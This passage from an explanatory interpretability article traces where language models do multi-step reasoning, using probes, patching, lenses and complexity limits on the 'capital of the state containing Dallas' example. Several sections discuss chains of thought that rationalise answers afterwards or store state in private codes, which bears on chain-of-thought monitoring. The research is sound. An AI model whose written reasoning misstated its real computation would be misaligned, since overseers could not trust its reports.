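# Where a language model's reasoning takes place: tracing it across layers and tokens

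## What would it mean to find a model's reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. Most current models use a design called the transformer. These models often answer questions that take a person several steps. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, want to know where those steps take place. They might take place in the numbers the network computes between the question and the first word of the answer, in the text many models write before they answer, or partly in each.

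*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct completion is "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model may do the same, in which case "Texas" is an intermediate step that it works out somewhere between the prompt and the answer, since the word appears in neither. Or the model may have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in its training text that it memorised the completion and never needs the state.

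### From a sentence to a grid

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The example text has eight words after the opening "Fact:", and we can treat each one as a token here. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,560 numbers and there are 34 layers.

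A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head gives every token up to and including the current one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The head then mixes transformed copies of those tokens' vectors in those proportions. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that if x(i, l) stands for the vector of token i after layer l,

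x(i, l) = x(i, l − 1) + A(i, l) + M(i, l)

where A is the summed output of the attention heads, which can draw on tokens 1 to i, and M is the output of the MLP, which draws on token i alone. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer actively removes it.

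After the last layer, the model converts the final vector of the last token, "is", into a score for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Austin" gets the highest probability. This run from the input tokens through all the layers to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass.

A forward pass can be drawn as a grid, with the tokens along the bottom and the layers up the side. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer based on this grid. Each cell is the residual-stream vector of one token after one layer, so eight tokens and 34 layers give 272 cells. Attention only reaches backwards, so a cell depends only on lower cells in its own column and in the columns to its left. The six columns before "Dallas" therefore cannot contain anything the model derived from "Dallas". If the model works out which state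 Dallas is in during this forward pass, it does so in the column over "Dallas" or "is", which leaves 68 cells to search.

To produce each new token, the model appends the previous one to its input and runs another forward pass, which adds a column on the right of the grid. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes this way before its final answer, because a user asked for it or because its training encouraged it. If the model first writes "Dallas is in Texas," all later columns can draw on the token "Texas" just as they could if the user had typed it. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly distinguish reasoning "in its head", meaning within the forward pass, from thinking out loud in a chain of thought.

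Later columns can draw on the written word, but they do not necessarily do so. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that contribute to the model's computation from those that mainly rationalise an answer after the fact. The reasoning that a company shows its users may also be a summary of the original text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can drop the hedging and backtracking and add a coherence that the original lacked.

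### Vectors that stand for things

A person can't tell from reading a cell's 2,560 numbers that they encode Texas. Researchers usually work on the assumption that a model encodes a concept as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers. A cell can contain more or less of that pattern, and it can contain many directions at once. The cell over "Dallas", for example, might have a component for the city, one for being a place name and one for Texas. Here, a representation means a vector or direction that stands for something.

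"Stands for" has to mean more than "varies along with". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. It carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the feature; and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman measures information as mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about one thing on learning another:

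I(state; vector) = H(state) − H(state | vector)

where H is entropy, the average surprise. The Dallas prompt shows how little this first condition demands. A city's name (setting aside names that several states share) fixes its state, so the vector for "Dallas" carries full information about Texas before the first layer has done any work. What matters is whether the model has turned that information into something its later layers can and do use.

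One tool researchers use to find out is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the state, from cells collected over many prompts and then tested on cells held back from training. A high score shows that the property can be decoded from the cells, but *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this does not show the model uses it. A strong enough probe may also learn the task on its own, which here would mean learning which city lies in which state. Another tool, a lens, also decodes cells but doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It turns a cell into a ranked list of words, in the simplest version by applying the model's own final readout to an earlier layer.

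Unlike probes and lenses, ablation and patching interfere with the model. Ablation means removing or blanking part of the model or its text to see what is lost. A researcher might set a cell to zero, set it to its average over many texts, or delete a written sentence. Zeroing is crude because it can push the model into a state that never normally occurs, which may itself cause some of the damage.

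Patching means replacing a cell, or part of it, with its value from another run. For example, we can run the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", save a cell's value, paste it into the same cell in the Dallas run, and see whether the answer moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer this to ablation because it controls for everything the two prompts share. For the same reason, patching can't be used to locate what they share. Both prompts ask for a capital, so we can't use this pair to find which cells represent that request.

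### Four things "hold" can mean

Suppose someone now claims that the cell over "Dallas" at layer 20 holds the step "Texas". The sentence could mean any of these:

- Readable: a probe or lens can decode "Texas" from the cell.
- Necessary: if a researcher takes "Texas" out of the cell, the model no longer answers "Austin".
- Sufficient: putting "California" there instead is enough to make the model answer "Sacramento".
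- Unique: this is the only such place.

Information is used if altering it changes what the model does next. Necessity and sufficiency are both ways of being used. Almost every combination of the four is possible, so evidence for one does not generally establish the others.

A model might have memorised "Austin" as the continuation of this kind of sentence about Dallas. Because texts about Dallas often mention Texas, the cell may still contain a Texas direction. A probe would find that direction, but erasing it would not change the answer. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of how several sciences use the word "representation", makes the general point that potential use does not entail actual use. It adds that any choice of decoder assumes something about what the system itself could decode. A probe can also miss information that is present, since a linear probe detects only directions and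 a model might encode Texas in some other form.

A cell can also matter without containing the reasoning step. If we blank the cell over "Dallas" at layer 1, the model loses the city and therefore the answer, though it may not have worked out any state by that layer. The experiment would show that the model needs something in the cell, but not that the cell contains Texas. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which deals with image models, therefore treats what information is present and what information the model uses as separate questions, and argues that intervening without a probe leaves the cell's role ambiguous.

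Necessity and sufficiency are easy to confuse because a single patch can seem to be evidence for both. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. An AND gate needs both of its inputs. Similarly, a model might name a capital only when two routes lead to it, one through the state and one through a remembered link between the city and the capital. Removing "Texas" would then stop the model from answering "Austin", so the state step is necessary. But inserting "California" would not be sufficient to produce "Sacramento", because the remembered link would still favour Austin.

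In an OR arrangement either input is enough, so the pattern reverses. Some models have backup attention heads, which are mostly inactive while the usual route works and take over when it fails. Putting "California" into the cell changes the answer to "Sacramento", because the usual route carries it through. If "Texas" is removed without a replacement, a backup may recover the state from elsewhere, so the model still answers "Austin". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, likewise notes that patching can pick out activations that are sufficient to restore an answer but not necessary for it.

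Neither property guarantees the other, so it makes sense to score both on each example. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does this with a task close to the Dallas prompt. A model that handles both images and text is given an image of a national flag and has to name the capital, with the country as the intermediate step. The paper scores each example yes or no for necessity and for sufficiency, and separately reports the share that passes both. The sufficiency test starts from a run in which a plain grey image replaces the flag and the model answers wrongly. It then checks whether restoring only the components for the country brings back the right answer.

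Sufficiency has weaker and stronger versions. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates repair within a prompt from transfer between prompts. Cutting "Texas" out of the Dallas run and putting it back is repair, and if "Austin" returns, the cell contributed something. Moving the same content into the Oakland run and getting "Austin" there is transfer, which is a harder test because the content has to keep its meaning in a new context. Even then, the patch might be carrying the answer "Austin" rather than "Texas". Quirke checks for this with a control patch from a prompt that has the same answer but a different computation. If the control moves the output just as far, the first patch has not shown that "Texas" was transferred. An edit may also succeed by activating a route that was inactive on the original prompt, in which case the answer changes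 but the experiment has not found the route the model normally uses.

Uniqueness is the strongest claim and the one most often left implicit. A cell can pass every other test without being the only one that does. The residual stream carries its contents upwards, so if "Texas" is readable, necessary and sufficient at layer 20 over the "Dallas" token, it may be all three at layer 19 as well. A cell may also be the only one from which a probe can read "Texas" and still play no part in the answer. To show that a cell the model uses is unique, a researcher would have to test the other cells too, including in combination, because two cells that can each make up for the loss of the other will both look unnecessary when removed one at a time.

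Li and colleagues use "mechanistic localizability" to mean that a researcher can isolate a compact part of the model and change the behaviour predictably by intervening on it. They note that this can fail when the computation is real but distributed. So a model may work out Texas even if a search for a single Texas cell fails.

### Three kinds of evidence

Probes and patches examine one cell at a time. To study a model's reasoning as a whole, researchers usually use three broader kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

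An accuracy test measures how the share of correct answers changes when a researcher removes or replaces a part, such as a layer, a set of cells or a written sentence. It is a good way to find out whether the model needs that part to get such problems right, but it can miss a change of method because it counts only right and wrong answers. For example, a model that loses "Texas" but still reaches Austin through a memorised link gets the same score as before.

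Saliency is a score for how much each input token, written sentence or cell contributes to an output. Researchers compute it from the model's gradients, for instance, or by deleting pieces of the input. It is suited to measuring how heavily a particular answer depended on each piece. On the Dallas prompt, we would expect "Dallas" to score high whether the model identified the state first or took the shortcut. Scores over input tokens can't identify "Texas", because "Texas" is not in the input. Scores over cells might point to a region of the grid, but they wouldn't show what the cells contain.

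Self-explanation is the model's own account, in words, of how it reached an answer. If asked why it said "Austin", the model may well reply that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Of the three, only self-explanation names the intermediate step. But the model could produce the same sentence after taking the shortcut, since this is how anyone would explain the answer. The degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the answer is called faithfulness. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, requiring that the model's internal activity encode the content of the stated step and that this encoding causally contribute to the output. By that standard, "Texas" would have to be both readable and used somewhere in the grid, and the wording of the explanation can't show that it was either.

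An explanation that a model generates after it outputs "Austin" cannot have helped produce that answer, because the explanation's tokens come later. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can both describe the reasoning and be part of it.

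## Why does the architecture spread reasoning over layers and tokens?

Each cell in the grid draws only on lower cells in its own and earlier columns. So once a model has worked out an intermediate step in one cell, only higher cells in the same or later columns can use it during that forward pass.

Suppose "Texas" first appears in the column over "Dallas" after layer 20 of a 34-layer model. The column over "is" can read it at layer 21 at the earliest, so the model has only layers 21 to 34 to retrieve the state and find its capital. The first 20 layers over "is" cannot use it, even though "is" comes later in the sentence.

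This can lead to mistakes. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe a user telling Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. The model first gives advice on footwear for a river bank, then says that Fred will very probably find a cash machine there. They base their explanation on experiments with another model, Gemma2-9B, in which the lower cells over "bank" mixed both meanings and only the higher ones settled on the river. The lower layers of later columns have no access to the settled meaning, so they may fall back on the usual link between banks and cash machines. The researchers add that newer models make this mistake much less often.

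### The way back down

Only a generated token takes information from the top of the grid back to the bottom. If the model writes "Texas", the word enters at the bottom of a new column, where all 34 layers can use it. But a token carries much less information than the cell used to choose it. That cell, at the top of the last column, has 2,560 numbers, while a choice among 250,000 vocabulary entries conveys at most about 18 bits, or as much as 18 yes-or-no answers.

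To avoid recomputing the whole grid for each new token, the software keeps a key-value cache. For every earlier token and every layer, it stores the two transformed copies of the cell that attention needs, a key and a value. The key helps set how much weight the token gets, and the value is what the attention head mixes in. The rule still applies, because layer 5 of a new column can only read the cache entries for layer 5, which the model computed from cells after layer 4. The first 20 layers of a new column therefore can't read a result that first appeared after layer 20 of an old one. Nothing in a later column changes the old entries.

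The text determines everything in the cache, because each old cell depends only on the model's weights and the tokens up to its own column. If we delete the cache and rerun the model on the same text, we get the same cells, apart from small rounding differences.

Mozer and colleagues report an exchange in which a user asks Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher" or "lower". The model answers "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. Given the same text, a forward pass computes the same cells, and the only random step is when the software draws a token. So the model could not have picked a number at random without writing it down. It could still have answered consistently by keeping to the range that its earlier replies allowed. Writing the number down does not guarantee consistent answers. Gemini 3 Thinking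 wrote in its reasoning that it had chosen 42, and then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

### How many steps fit in one pass

Two steps are in series when the second needs the result of the first. Every move in the grid goes up one layer, so a 34-layer model can do at most 34 layer steps in series before it writes its first token. A longer prompt adds columns, which let the model do more work side by side, but it doesn't add layers. Each written token allows up to 34 more steps. After T written tokens, the limit for the next prediction is

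34 × (T + 1)

which comes to 3,434 for a chain of thought of 100 tokens. A model reaches this limit only if each token conveys a result from the top of one pass that the next pass needs at the bottom, and many written words do nothing of the kind.

The limit matters in puzzles like the following. Five cups start in the order ABCDE, and each instruction either swaps the first two cups or moves the last cup to the front. The sequence swap, move, swap, move gives BACDE, EBACD, BEACD and finally DBEAC. The model can't get the answer by counting how often each instruction occurs, because swap then move gives EBACD, while move then swap gives AEBCD. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) attributes the usual difficulty in this kind of task to combining the events, since a language model normally reads each one correctly but the state depends on all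 of them.

The obvious method uses one layer per instruction. A layer combines the current order of the cups with the next instruction and passes the new order to the layer above. Each new order then appears at least one layer higher than the last, and our model runs out of layers after 34 instructions.

A faster method uses the fact that any two neighbouring instructions amount to a single rearrangement. One round of work can combine all the instructions in pairs, the next can combine the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes log₂ n rounds for n instructions, or ten rounds for 1,024. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of problems including this one, the number of layers needed grows as log n. They point out that the proof is about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them.

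With either method, the number of layers has to grow with the number of instructions, but a trained model has a fixed number of layers. The model can avoid this limit by writing out the order of the cups after every instruction, because each forward pass then only has to find the latest order and apply one instruction to it.

### What the theory proves

Theorists make this precise by fixing a model's depth, letting its input length n grow, and comparing the model with circuits built from simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1) and can read any number of inputs. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) informally describes TC0 as the problems that extremely parallel computation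 can solve.

A transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that, in a standard mathematical model of transformers, everything a forward pass computes falls within the complexity class TC0. According to an overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them in TC0. The class is broad enough to include sorting, multiplication and division.

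The cup puzzle probably lies outside TC0. Working out where five items end up after a sequence of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in the class NC1, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the puzzle at every length. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. The argument works only for five or more cups, because a fixed-depth shortcut exists for four.

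The bounds also depend on how precisely the model stores its numbers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* allows each number a few bits times log n, which is enough to represent a position in the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than is practical. Real models usually store each number in a fixed 16 or 32 bits and round after every operation. For models with fixed precision, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a tighter limit called AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. An AC0 circuit of fixed depth can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. The cup puzzle is at least as hard, so a fixed-precision model can't solve it when it is long enough, and this conclusion requires no unproven assumption. Li, Liu and colleagues leave open whether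 the TC0 limit holds for floating-point numbers whose precision grows with log n, if the model rounds after each addition.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies puzzles like this one by the algebraic structure of their moves. It finds that greater numerical precision may let a transformer track more kinds of state, but not the rearrangements of five items if the usual conjecture holds.

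A chain of thought changes the picture, by an amount that depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what a transformer of fixed depth can solve with different numbers of written steps:

| Written steps for input of length n | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most those solvable with memory proportional to log n |
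| About n | All that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cup puzzle |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

The third row is a real gain over the first only if TC0 and NC1 differ. The proofs of what a transformer can do with a chain of thought also assume idealised attention, in which each head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects. They require small changes to the standard design, such as hiding the current token from attention. The upper limits hold without these changes. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

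Li, Liu and colleagues show how the gain comes about by building a transformer that evaluates a circuit with T gates, one gate per written token. At each step, attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the text, the MLP computes the output, and the model writes it as the next token. Even a result from deep in the circuit then enters the next column at the bottom layer, so the following step can again use the transformer's full depth. The model needs different weights for each input length, which is one reason to treat the construction as a proof of what is possible rather than a description of real models.

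They also trained small transformers on rearrangements of five items. Even shallow models did well with a chain, but without one, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five values. To check that the chain didn't help merely by supplying more training data, they trained a third set of models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding those results back in as tokens. These models didn't solve the task well.

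But not every written step needs its own token. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study the task of multiplying k hidden entries in a list of 1s and −1s. A model can do this with k − 1 written multiplications. They prove that training can move the work into log₂ k layers by gradually removing the written steps. For 16 entries, four layers replace 15 multiplications. The proof covers a simplified transformer, and it doesn't contradict the limits above because TC0 circuits can solve this task. But it means we can't work out how many tokens a task required by counting the steps in a chain of thought.

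### How much can a model do without its chain?

Proofs that suitable weights exist say little about a model that somebody has already trained. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, start from an arbitrary trained transformer and ask how well it can do without the content of its chain. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it, averaged over inputs of length n:

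ceiling = highest value of Pr[circuit's output = correct answer]

Suppose we let a model finish its chain of thought, then replace the chain with something that doesn't depend on it, such as filler text or a restatement of the question. The forward passes that wrote the original chain no longer affect the answer. What remains is a fixed number of passes of fixed depth, which together make up another fixed-depth circuit. The accuracy after the replacement therefore can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained, and

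accuracy lost ≥ original accuracy − ceiling

The bound assumes numbers with about log n bits, and a separate version covers fixed precision. It limits what can be computed only as n grows, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table.

To test it, He and colleagues use a version of the cup puzzle limited to the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. With all 120, a circuit could count the odd rearrangements and rule out half the answers. With 60, it can do essentially no better than chance on long inputs (1/60, or about 0.017), assuming a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Small transformers trained with a chain got every sequence right, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019.

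Other small models learned the task without a chain, with the correct running result as a training target at every position. The two-layer models could follow about 8 rearrangements, the four-layer models about 30 and the eight-layer models about 110. That is between 4 and 14 rearrangements per layer, so these models had learned a better method than handling one per layer, but the number they could follow was still limited.

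He and colleagues then tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, for which nobody knows the ceiling. They replaced each chain and forced the model to answer at once. On MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems, the accuracy of four models fell by 0.52 to 0.60, leaving it between 0.13 and 0.33. The accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 0.82 on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition, and by 0.69 on the 2025 problems.

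These losses show that the models relied on their chains, but not that the problems require one. One of the paper's control tasks is addition modulo 60, which a single pass can in principle do at any length, so its ceiling is 1. Small models trained with a chain still fell to chance on it without the chain. The larger models show the same gap between what is possible and what a model has learned. Given the rearrangement puzzle in words, Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 on sequences of four with its chain and at most 0.03 without it. A two-layer transformer trained for the purpose can follow eight rearrangements in a single pass, although the wording makes Qwen3's task somewhat harder.

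In two further tests, shuffling the sentences of the finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045 on any model and benchmark. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. Once the chain is finished, the model apparently needs little more than an intact sentence that states the answer. These tests don't show whether the order of the sentences mattered while the model was writing them.

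He and colleagues conclude that all serial reasoning happens in the chain of thought. This is true if "serial" refers to steps whose number has to grow with the input. But each forward pass also computes through the layers in sequence, so even in a long chain of thought, part of the work on every token happens in the layers.

### Written tokens as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning should be treated as stored state, not as an explanation. State is the information a process keeps from one cycle so that the next can continue. The paper compares the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would write down results they expect to need, leave out most of the work that produced those results, and perhaps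 use abbreviations that only they understand.

A list of intermediate results can be necessary for a calculation without showing how the calculation was done. For example, the Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, so a program can append them one at a time and reread the list at each step. The program needs the list to get to 42, but the list doesn't show whether it added up products or used the closed formula 252 / 6. The entries also may not mean what they appear to mean. If a program added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 when it read the number back, its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and someone reading it at face value would get every entry wrong.

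Levy and colleagues are right that the text determines everything the next forward pass can compute, as we saw with the cache. But their description of tokens as the sole carrier of state between cycles is easy to misread. If the model works out "Texas" at layer 20 while writing some other word, later columns can read that cell from layer 21 upwards, even if the word "Texas" never appears. The person in the room can't do this; to match a transformer, they would have to relive every earlier interval after each reset, including the arithmetic they never wrote down. An unwritten result can only move up through the layers, so it can't support an indefinitely long series of steps. The results that sustain such a series have to pass through tokens, in some code or other.

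The Catalan examples show that written reasoning could omit the method or use a private code, but not that this happens in language models. For that, Levy and colleagues rely on experiments in which the text left out things that influenced the answer, or in which models didn't use details they had written. These experiments support the claim that written reasoning isn't a reliable explanation, but at one point they go further and say outright that it isn't a faithful one. They also acknowledge a reason to expect some overlap between the written reasoning and the model's computation, since learning from enormous amounts of ordinary language may push models to store state in words that mean roughly what they mean to us.

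Written reasoning can be both a model's state and an explanation. If a model solves the cup puzzle by writing BACDE, EBACD and so on, and reads the letters back as we do, then the text is its state and also shows which intermediate results it used, though not how each forward pass applied an instruction. To find out whether the model reads the letters that way, we could change one of the written orders and see whether the later ones change to match.

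### Overlapping directions and shared work

Reasoning can also be spread out within a single cell. When directions are at exact right angles to one another, a model can change the amount of one without affecting the rest, but a vector of 2,560 numbers has room for only 2,560 such directions. A language model needs to represent far more concepts than that, which it can do by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

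Concepts stored as directions in the same cell interfere with each other, because two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for 2,560 dimensions. Reading one concept from a cell that contains k others at equal strength typically gives an error of about √(k/d). That is 0.09 for 20 other concepts and 0.2 for 100, so the arrangement works as long as few concepts are active at once. Because of this interference, a probe for "Texas" may also respond slightly to unrelated concepts, and erasing the Texas direction removes a little of them too.

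All layers share the same residual stream, which adds to the crowding. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Several layers can also write the same concept. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the amount of "Texas" in a cell is a sum:

u · x(i, l) = u · x(i, 0) + the sum over layers m = 1 to l of u · (A(i, m) + M(i, m))

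where u is the Texas direction, x(i, 0) is the token's starting vector, and the dot measures how much of that direction a vector contains. Suppose five layers each contribute 0.2, and later layers need a total of 0.7 to find Austin. Removing any one of the five leaves 0.8, and the answer stays the same. Removing two leaves 0.6, and the model fails. A researcher who removed one layer at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

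Lindsey and colleagues allow for this in the tool they use to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later ones. A single feature can then represent work that the original model divides among several layers. But the substitute only approximates the original, so a feature found in it still has to be tested in the model itself.

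## What happens across the layers before the model writes a word?

Researchers follow a step such as "Texas" up the grid by applying a lens to the cells below the final prediction. The results depend partly on which lens they use.

### Turning a cell into words

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats every cell as if it were already at the top. It applies the model's final readout, which rescales a cell to a standard size, multiplies it by the unembedding (a matrix W with one row for each vocabulary entry) and converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. For a cell x, this gives

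logit lens(x) = softmax(W · norm(x))

Using this lens means assuming that the later layers add nothing. The assumption works well near the top. Lower down, the model may store a concept in a form that later layers still have to convert, and the lens often returns unrelated fragments of words.

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens (2023) to correct for this. For each layer, it learns a linear map and an offset that bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This makes it good at guessing the output early, but less useful for finding the steps in between. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried it on a prompt whose intermediate step is "Mars" and whose answer is "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the model. They found that in the lower layers, its advantage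 over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the offset, which is the same whatever the cell contains.

Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is based on what a small change to a cell does to the cells at the top. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. For Gemma-3-4B-it it has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, and each entry gives the change in one number of a top cell per unit change in one number of the lower cell. Gurnee and colleagues compute an average Jacobian for each layer l:

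J(l) = average of ∂x(j, L) / ∂x(i, l)

Here L is the last layer, and the average runs over all tokens i, all tokens j from i onwards, and 1,000 samples of text. The lens multiplies a cell by this matrix before applying the model's normal readout:

J-lens(x) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · x))

If J(l) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

For example, suppose a cell has just two numbers, (3, 0), and the first stands for Texas. If the row of W for "Texas" is (0, 1), only the second number counts toward the score, so the logit lens gives "Texas" a 0, ignoring the rescaling. If later layers typically add half of the first number to the second, J(l) turns the cell into (3, 1.5), and the score becomes 1.5.

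The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different texts. In the Dallas prompt, slightly strengthening "Texas" should make "Austin" more likely. In a sentence about neighbouring states, it might favour "Oklahoma" instead. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes these local effects with the model's general tendency to say "Texas". Over many texts, the local effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the general tendency. Because the average includes effects on later tokens, "Texas" can rank highly in a cell even if the model is about to write something else.

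Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found more of the steps than the other lenses on every set, but it was the worst at predicting the next token. On two-step questions, erasing the J-lens direction for the intermediate step changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other lenses. So the J-lens directions seem closer to the ones the model computes with, though the logit lens finds many of the same steps in the upper layers.

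The J-lens can only show concepts that are a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". In roughly the lowest third of Claude's layers, its word lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something the lens fails to detect.

A concept can also be readable from a cell in a form that word lists miss. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, studied models that produce both text and images. They took a cell from a question such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on, inserted it into a request for a picture, and had the model draw it. When the cell came from the last word of the description ("animal" here), at a layer chosen for each model, the drawings showed the unnamed object, such as the elephant, for at least two thirds of the 16 questions in all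 five models. The logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens ranked the object among their ten most likely words for at most four questions per model. The test was small, but the result suggests that a word's absence from a lens's list is weak evidence that the cell lacks the concept.

### One calculation on its way up

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49. The calculation takes three successive steps, 4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42 and 42 + 7 = 49, but the model writes neither 21 nor 42. In the column over the last token, the J-lens shows none of the three numbers in the lowest third of the layers. All three then rise in the ranking together until 21 reaches first place about 71% of the way up the layers. The number 42 reaches first place about eight percentage points higher, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers.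 These depths are approximate because the researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so eight points is a gap of two samples.

The order fits a step-by-step calculation, but a ranking can't show that Claude uses 21 to get 42. To test this, the researchers averaged the cells from many prompts in which the first result was some other number v, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the cell at a single layer:

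x′ = x + mean(cells with v) − mean(cells with 21)

With v = 30, for example, a model that still doubles the number and adds 7 should answer 67. Replacing 21 in this way changed the answer about 71% of the way up the layers, but had no effect lower or higher. Replacing 42 worked at about 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. So each number affects the answer only over a short stretch of layers, at about the depth where it tops the J-lens list. Replacing 21 higher up presumably fails because the model has already doubled it. Lower down, the model may not have worked out 21 yet and may write it in after the edit.

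Another test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the J-lens directions. Replacing 21 with 63 across the upper half of the layers made the top answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7), while replacing 42 with 63 made it 70 (63 + 7). If the edit had pushed a fixed number towards the output, both replacements would have given the same answer.

The J-lens misses parts of the calculation. The number 2 never appears by itself, but "doubled" does, and changing it to "tripled" makes the model answer 70. The same kind of swap with 4 or 17 has almost no effect, even though both numbers are in the prompt and the answer depends on them. Sonnet apparently does the first addition in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

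### Two facts in a row

Earlier research also used questions like the Dallas one, because the first fact provides a natural intermediate step, called the bridge entity. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this work by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 study in which Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second fact.

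Biran and colleagues suggested a reason in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). According to the survey, they found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it, and that many wrong answers occur when the first step finishes too late. They tested this with back-patching, copying a cell from a higher layer into a lower one and rerunning the layers in between. This gave the model more layers in which to use its late result and corrected some of the errors. Yu and colleagues (2025) built a similar route into the model itself so that lower layers could reuse information from higher layers at other tokens, and accuracy on two-step questions rose substantially.

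In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found an internal representation of "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they gave it the Dallas prompt, and replacing it with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues looked for the same intermediate step in Gemma-3-4B-it and mapped the tokens and layers at which the replacement works.

### Choosing a direction to edit

Their main tool is a swap, which changes only the part of a cell that stands for one word. If d(old) and d(new) are directions of length one for the old and new words, the swap is

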